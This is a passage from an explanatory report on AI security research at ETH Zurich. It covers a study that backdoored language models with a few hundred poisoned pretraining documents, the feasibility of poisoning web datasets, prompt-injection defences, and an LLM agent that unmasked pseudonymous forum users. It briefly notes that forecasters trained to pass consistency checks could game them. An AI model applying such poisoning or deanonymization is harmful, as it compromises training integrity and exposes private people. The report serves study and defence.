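These results do not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the pretraining attacks produced only gibberish or a change of language. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In the language-switching experiments, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The fine-tuning attack produced harmful behaviour, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which companies usually control much more closely than data from the web.

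An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argued in its own account of the study that this had always been the main obstacle, since an attacker who was sure of getting one page included could make that page longer. Paleka had worked on this obstacle in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a paper led by Carlini and co-written with Tramèr and others. It estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. In Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, that would amount to about 0.27% of the text, far more than the 2025 attack needed. The estimate is an upper limit, and developers can filter what they collect, but a few hundred documents are much easier to get past a filter than 155,000.

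Later research has not settled how widely the constant-number finding applies. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, also uses gibberish and language switching, but it measures how much poisoned data harms a model's predictions on clean text. A backdoor is supposed to leave those predictions intact, so the two studies measure different effects.

### Harder to solve and to evaluate

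Gibberish was a partly practical choice of target behaviour, because researchers can measure it in a model that has only been through pretraining, whereas they can reliably test for behaviours such as writing deliberately insecure code only after further training. This is an example of a wider difficulty that Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr described earlier in 2025 in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

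For a decade, researchers on attacks against machine learning had concentrated on small changes to images. Although that problem has an exact definition, that no change below a given size may alter the model's answer, progress was slow, and many published defences failed when other researchers attacked them more carefully. According to the paper, the problem is harder for language models. There is no comparable definition of a harmful answer, an attacker can write anything instead of adjusting a few pixels, and it is difficult to know whether a defence has survived because it is strong or because nobody has found the right wording. The four warned that another decade of work might produce little meaningful progress.

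CaMeL partly answers the pessimistic argument, because its rules about where data may go are exact even though the model inside remains vulnerable. These rules can block a payment to a stranger, but they cannot stop the model from answering a request for dangerous information, where the harm lies in the meaning of the text. The pessimistic argument therefore remains strongest for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

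Automated attackers might make it easier to evaluate defences. With Carlini, Debenedetti and others, Rando built *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing whether AI systems can break published defences for image classifiers without human help. A system that did this well could test a new defence before anyone relied on it, although criminals could use the same ability.

In April 2026, Rando listed his interests at Anthropic as poisoning of frontier models, red-teaming at scale, models' emerging offensive capabilities, and agent security. He also supervises junior researchers on fellowships. A June 2026 copy of the bibliography entry *Javier Rando* lists nothing newer than the October 2025 poisoning paper, but safety staff at a company do not publish everything they work on.

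### Paleka and the evaluation of forecasters

Paleka stayed at ETH longer. Tramèr's homepage still listed him as a doctoral student in April 2026, and public sources document no later post.

His own research has dealt with another evaluation problem, how to judge an AI system when nobody yet knows the right answer. For example, if a model forecasts a 60% chance of an event in 2028, its users cannot compare the forecast with the outcome until then. But they can ask the model related questions now and check whether its answers are consistent.

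Suppose the model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. If it bet according to these probabilities, it would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. It would spend 1.10 on both tickets and get back 1, because exactly one pays out, for a certain loss of 0.10. If the two probabilities added up to only 0.90, a bettor could buy both tickets from the model and make a certain profit of 0.10. The size of this profit measures how inconsistent the model is.

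The same method works for other logical relations. For example, a model should not assign a higher probability to a party winning an election and raising taxes than to the party winning the election. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues automatically generated many sets of related questions and calculated how much a bettor could win from each forecaster. They compared these amounts with Brier scores, the usual measure of accuracy, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

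This correlation makes the checks useful as an early warning, but they cannot replace comparing forecasts with actual outcomes. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the first check perfectly, even though its forecasts are useless. If developers trained a model to pass the checks, it might become consistent without becoming more accurate, and the correlation would disappear.

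Many researchers use a quicker method, asking a model about past events that occurred after its training data ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka, Shashwat Goel, Jonas Geiping and Tramèr, explains why such tests can overstate a model's ability. Information from the future can leak in, for instance when a forecaster with a search engine finds an old article that someone updated after the event. Even without leaks, a good score on one collection of questions may not carry over to the questions people need answered. The four therefore urged caution about claims that AI had matched human forecasters.

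Live tournaments avoid the first problem, because the answers do not exist when forecasters submit their predictions. AI systems took the top two places in one such tournament, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson treats as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. The warning about leaks was a good reason to distrust earlier claims of parity, but it does not apply to these results. It is still unclear how well tournament scores carry over to other forecasts.

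Paleka took up that question in *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter*, which he started around 2022 to write about AI research. As of June 2026, the directory Reletter listed 35 issues, the latest from late 2025. One is titled "Even superhuman AI forecasters are only as good as your questions", and another discusses using reinforcement learning to train forecasters. In the latest issue, he recommended writing in public and said the 34 posts he wrote during his doctorate had improved his life and work.

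### Identifying people behind pseudonyms

Paleka's most prominent recent study is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). People who post under a pseudonym often gradually reveal where they live, what they do for a living or what they like. An investigator could put these details together, but the work takes hours, and that effort protected most people. The study tested whether this protection still holds. Paleka and Simon Lermen contributed equally, and the other authors included Carlini, Tramèr and Michael Aerni of ETH.

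Such a study requires knowing who the users really are, but the team did not want to unmask people who had chosen to be anonymous. They therefore took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their profiles, and asked an AI agent with web access to identify them. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

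The team also tested the agent on real anonymised interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct, though they could not fully confirm this.

In larger experiments, the team compared language models with an older technique developed to match anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles. The task was to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. The attack did not have to produce a guess for every user, and the team adjusted it so that 99% of its guesses were right. At that setting, the language models found 45.1% of the accounts and the older technique found 0.1%. The team also split the Reddit histories of 5,000 users into two parts a year apart, and the models matched the two parts for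 about a third of the users at the same level of reliability.

People who reveal less are much harder to identify. In a test that used only opinions about films and allowed one wrong guess in ten, the models identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

The headline rates probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and removing the link afterwards doesn't remove any other identifying details they shared. Every LinkedIn user in the large experiment also had an account in the candidate pool. A real attacker often would not know whether a target had one, and Lermen and colleagues point out that guesses become less trustworthy when a match is unlikely. If only 100 of 10,000 targets had an account in the pool, the attack would find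 about 45 of them at the rates in the experiment. If it also made wrong guesses about the other 9,900 at the same rate as before, about one in 220, it would name about 45 wrong people, so about half of its guesses would be false.

That would not reassure the people it named, rightly or wrongly. The models used clues that a skilled human would also have noticed, but finding them now costs less. Lermen and colleagues withheld the agent and its exact instructions to make misuse harder, but they built it from commercially available models. They see no simple technical fix, because the posts that reveal who people are also make online communities worth reading.

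## Other recent graduates and the employers recruiting in Zurich, 2024–2026

Rando's move to a frontier developer is unusual for the two labs. In March 2026 the SRI Lab's list of past doctoral students and postdocs had 19 names, none of them with a post at such a company. By the job titles on the list, most had started companies or stayed in research:

| Occupation | People | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
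| Company founder | 8 | LatticeFlow (2), LogicStar (2), NetFabric (2), Invariant Labs, anarchy.ai |
| Academic | 7 | SRI Lab (2), University of Illinois (2), Penn State, Technion, INSAIT |
| Employee of another company | 4 | ChainSecurity, DFINITY, Hitachi ABB Power Grids, Veezoo |
| Employee of a frontier developer | 0 | |

Seven of the eight founders were at ETH spin-offs. Only three of the 19 were at companies that mainly work on AI safety or security: Tsankov and Bielik at LatticeFlow, and Balunović at Invariant Labs.

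The list omits Fischer and Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, and Jingxuan He, who finished his doctorate in 2024. Adding them brings the total to 22 people, including ten founders and eight academics but still nobody at a frontier developer. Some entries are also out of date or hard to classify. The list gives Balunović as Invariant's chief technology officer nine months after Snyk bought the company. Max Baader and Timon Gehr still worked at SRI, so they are not alumni in the sense used here. Mark Niklas Müller is listed as both an SRI postdoc and a founder of LogicStar, but his SRI Lab profile from May 2026 describes the postdoc as past.

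Timing also explains part of the zero. Many of these people had chosen their careers before Anthropic opened an office in Zurich in 2025.

A larger group of students only wrote a bachelor's or master's thesis at SRI. An undated SRI Lab page lists more than 100 of them, along with what most of them did next. Two, Anian Ruoss and Miklós Horváth, went to DeepMind. Leaving out interns, 11 joined other parts of Google, and 14 took jobs at DeepCode, LatticeFlow or ChainSecurity, all companies that grew out of the lab. Another 19 began a doctorate at SRI. A job at Google or DeepMind may not involve security, so these numbers are better evidence of the employers' general appeal than of the supply of AI security researchers.

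The SPY Lab has had less time to produce graduates. Tramèr's January 2026 CV lists nine doctoral students and postdocs in the group, with a new employer for only one of them, Rando. In March 2026, Debenedetti was working for the AI Sequrity Company while finishing his degree.

### Jingxuan He and secure code

Jingxuan He studies the security of code that language models write. After completing his thesis, *Machine Learning for Code* (2024), he moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher with Dawn Song. At the SRI Lab, he published with Tsankov, Raychev, Singh, Balunović and Beurer-Kellner. His 2023 paper with Vechev on making code-writing models more secure won a Distinguished Paper Award at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

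*Security* (2026), the abstract of a talk he gave in Singapore in April, describes two benchmarks. CyberGym tests how well AI agents can find security flaws in software and reproduce known ones. BaxBench tests how often language models introduce flaws when they write code. An agent that scores well on CyberGym is useful to a company that wants to repair its software, but also to a criminal who wants to break into it.

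He has worked on two ways of making the code safer. One is to fine-tune the model on examples of secure code, and the other is to restrict the model while it writes. Programming languages often have a type system, a set of rules that keeps different kinds of data, such as numbers and text, apart. A model writes code a small piece at a time, so software can block any piece that would break these rules. If a function needs a number, for instance, the model cannot give it a person's name. In the abstract of *Security* for a Stanford audience, he wrote that this method provably eliminates entire classes of bugs.

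That guarantee resembles the ones ERAN gave for neural networks. It covers every program the model could write under the restriction, but it rules out only type errors, so a program could still let in a user who typed the wrong password.

According to his biography for the Singapore talk, leading AI developers, including Anthropic, have adopted his work. Former members of these labs can therefore influence frontier developers without joining them.

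### Anthropic and its neighbours

Anthropic announced its Zurich office in February 2025. The Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche reported in a November 2026 update to *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025) that about 20 people on LinkedIn listed their job as AI development for Anthropic in Zurich. About half had joined in the previous six months. LinkedIn profiles are a rough guide to team size, but these suggest that the team was small and growing quickly.

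Anthropic has rented about 2,500 square metres in the former Fraumünster post office, on the river Limmat, according to unnamed sources cited by the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger. Anthropic declined to comment. The offices should be ready in the first half of 2027. Property experts estimate that the space can hold about 150 workplaces, but some news outlets reported this as a plan to create 150 jobs. Anthropic has not said publicly how many people it intends to employ there.

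In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised jobs in Zurich for AI engineers and researchers at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year, as Benn (2026) reports in *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*. That is roughly two and a half to six times the average for an AI engineer in Switzerland, which the job site Swissdevjobs puts at about 113,600 francs. By November the company was recruiting in Zurich again, but didn't state the pay.

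Zurich was not cheap by American standards either. Benn cites a New York advertisement for a developer without management duties at $305,000 to $385,000, or 254,000 to 321,000 francs, though the comparison is rough because the jobs differ. The Zurich advertisements were also for AI engineers and researchers generally, so they do not show how much Anthropic wanted people who can attack or defend models.

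Anthropic also seeks out people it does not employ. Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026) describes a growing Swiss network of "ambassadors", researchers and a subsidiary of the telecoms company Swisscom. An event in Zurich on 1 June about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attracted researchers, founders, lawyers and technology chiefs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, is due to speak at ETH Zurich on 10 December. The topics listed in the university's announcement, *Global Lecture Series* (2026), include academia's role in frontier AI research and how to train the next generation of students.

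Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and OpenAI have Zurich offices too, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026). A Zurich office does not necessarily hire for safety or security, but Google's was involved in such research before the SPY Lab existed. Tramèr spent his year at Google Brain in Zurich, where Andreas Terzis hosted him. Terzis later co-wrote the CaMeL paper and the study of poisoning web-scale datasets.

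### Routes out of the labs

Joint papers are the most visible link between the SPY Lab and companies. Tramèr's CV lists 39 conference papers from 2023 to April 2026, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote 24 of them. Carlini worked at Google for much of that period before moving to Anthropic, so these papers reflect a long collaboration between two researchers more than a tie to either company. Microsoft researchers have also worked with the lab. Giovanni Cherubin, who co-wrote *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024), also co-wrote the paper on the capture-the-flag contest that Rando, Paleka and Debenedetti ran.

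Internships give students access to models, computing power and colleagues that a university may not have. Rando's internship at Meta led to the paper on pretraining poisoning, and Debenedetti's at Google led to CaMeL. Neither then took a job at the company where he had interned. Rando went to Anthropic, where his co-author Carlini also works, and Debenedetti joined the company of Ilia Shumailov, his co-author on CaMeL. Co-authorship predicted the next employer better than the internship did in both cases, but two cases cannot establish a rule.

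SRI's spin-offs are another route, because master's students can write their theses there. LatticeFlow hired at least two of its thesis students, Fabian Bosshard and Yannick Merkli, as machine learning engineers.

Tramèr is a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers, according to MATS's *Florian Tramèr*. People with no connection to ETH can therefore work with him without first getting a doctoral place in Zurich.

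Much of the group's outside money comes from funders concerned with AI safety. For 2024, Tramèr lists grants from Schmidt Sciences, FAR AI, the AI Safety Fund, Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed and the Foresight Institute, along with research awards from Google and Amazon. The Swiss National Science Foundation awarded a project grant in 2023.

Open Philanthropy recommended $130,000 for a benchmark of AI agents' ability to break published defences, a description that closely matches AutoAdvExBench. In *Florian Tramèr*, Schmidt Sciences describes funding a project to design guardrails against prompt injection and a formal programming framework to standardise them. Grants like these let a university group build tools that other researchers can use, even if no company would pay for them.

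### The dispute over brain drain

The Zurich newspaper NZZ calls the recruitment of Swiss-trained AI researchers a brain drain. According to NZZ, as summarised by Netzwoche in October 2026, ETH and its sister university EPFL give Switzerland the world's highest density of highly trained AI experts, and American companies hire many of the best. Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026, supported three doctoral researchers with money and mentors, and used a student association's hackathons to find recruits.

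Andreas Krause, who heads the centre, told the NZZ that a large share of its graduates go to big technology companies. He considers this a problem for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to develop and control its own technology. Krause is well placed to see where the graduates go, but he also co-founded LatticeFlow, which has to compete with these companies for engineers. The NZZ reports that there are no exact figures, so his impression is hard to check.

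The disagreement is partly about what counts as a loss. The NZZ counts as losses both graduates who work for Google or IBM in Switzerland and those who move to the United States. A graduate who joins Google in Zurich still lives and pays taxes there, and may later teach at ETH or start a company. *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (Zhang, 2026) treats the high density of industry researchers as part of Switzerland's rise as a technology hub. From the standpoint of sovereignty, however, work done at Google in Zurich still belongs to an American company.

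SRI's lists somewhat support the reply that local companies keep people in Zurich. Among its former thesis students, 14 joined the lab's spin-offs and 13 joined Google or DeepMind. The past doctoral students and postdocs who most clearly left Switzerland took academic posts, three in the United States, one in Israel and one in Bulgaria. Jingxuan He would be a sixth. Few people would call a professorship abroad a brain drain in the NZZ's sense, although Switzerland still loses the researcher. These lists cover one lab and go back many years, so they do not contradict what Krause has observed among recent graduates of a different centre.

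Spin-offs also may not resolve the concern about sovereignty, because foreign companies can buy them. Snyk, an American company, bought both DeepCode and Invariant Labs. Startupticker's *Data-Driven Analysis of Switzerland as an AI Hub* also links Switzerland's research strength to start-ups that end up with foreign buyers. After such a sale, the engineers may keep working in Zurich, but the foreign owner decides what they build.

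Whether researchers can publish may matter more for AI security than which country they work in. Anthropic and its partners published the 2025 poisoning study, so any developer can use its results. But a company can keep a finding to itself, and outsiders may never learn of it.

### Ties to Anthropic

The SPY Lab tests Anthropic's models and works with its researchers, and one of the lab's members has joined the company. A thesis student's account suggests that people there also like the company. Andrei Baroian, a Leiden master's student who was writing his thesis at SPY, told Calculemus' *Frontier Talks*, an interview on a Leiden University website: "Everyone is a big fan of Claude and Anthropic, almost as a culture". He attributed this to the lab's focus on security, and in the same interview he recommended an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. His remark is one enthusiastic person's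 impression of lunchtime conversation, and it is not evidence that the lab tests Anthropic's models less rigorously.

The published work gives some reason for confidence, because it includes two results that were unflattering to Anthropic. AgentDojo's first results included many successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote the 2026 study of pseudonyms, which identified some of the scientists in the company's redacted interviews.

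A bias in the choice of topics would be harder to detect, because nobody would notice a paper that was never written. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at Anthropic might avoid a project likely to embarrass the company. Tramèr's CV does not list Anthropic as a direct funder, although Anthropic helped set up the AI Safety Fund with other large developers and philanthropists. A wider mix of funders makes the group less dependent on any one company's approval, but it does not change which jobs its students want.

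Tramèr also had a more direct commercial interest. He describes himself as co-founder and academic adviser of Invariant Labs, which sold guardrails for AI agents, and the Schmidt Sciences grant supports his research on guardrails. He lists the role openly, and Schmidt Sciences mentions it on the same page as the grant, so readers can take it into account when the group compares guardrails with other defences.
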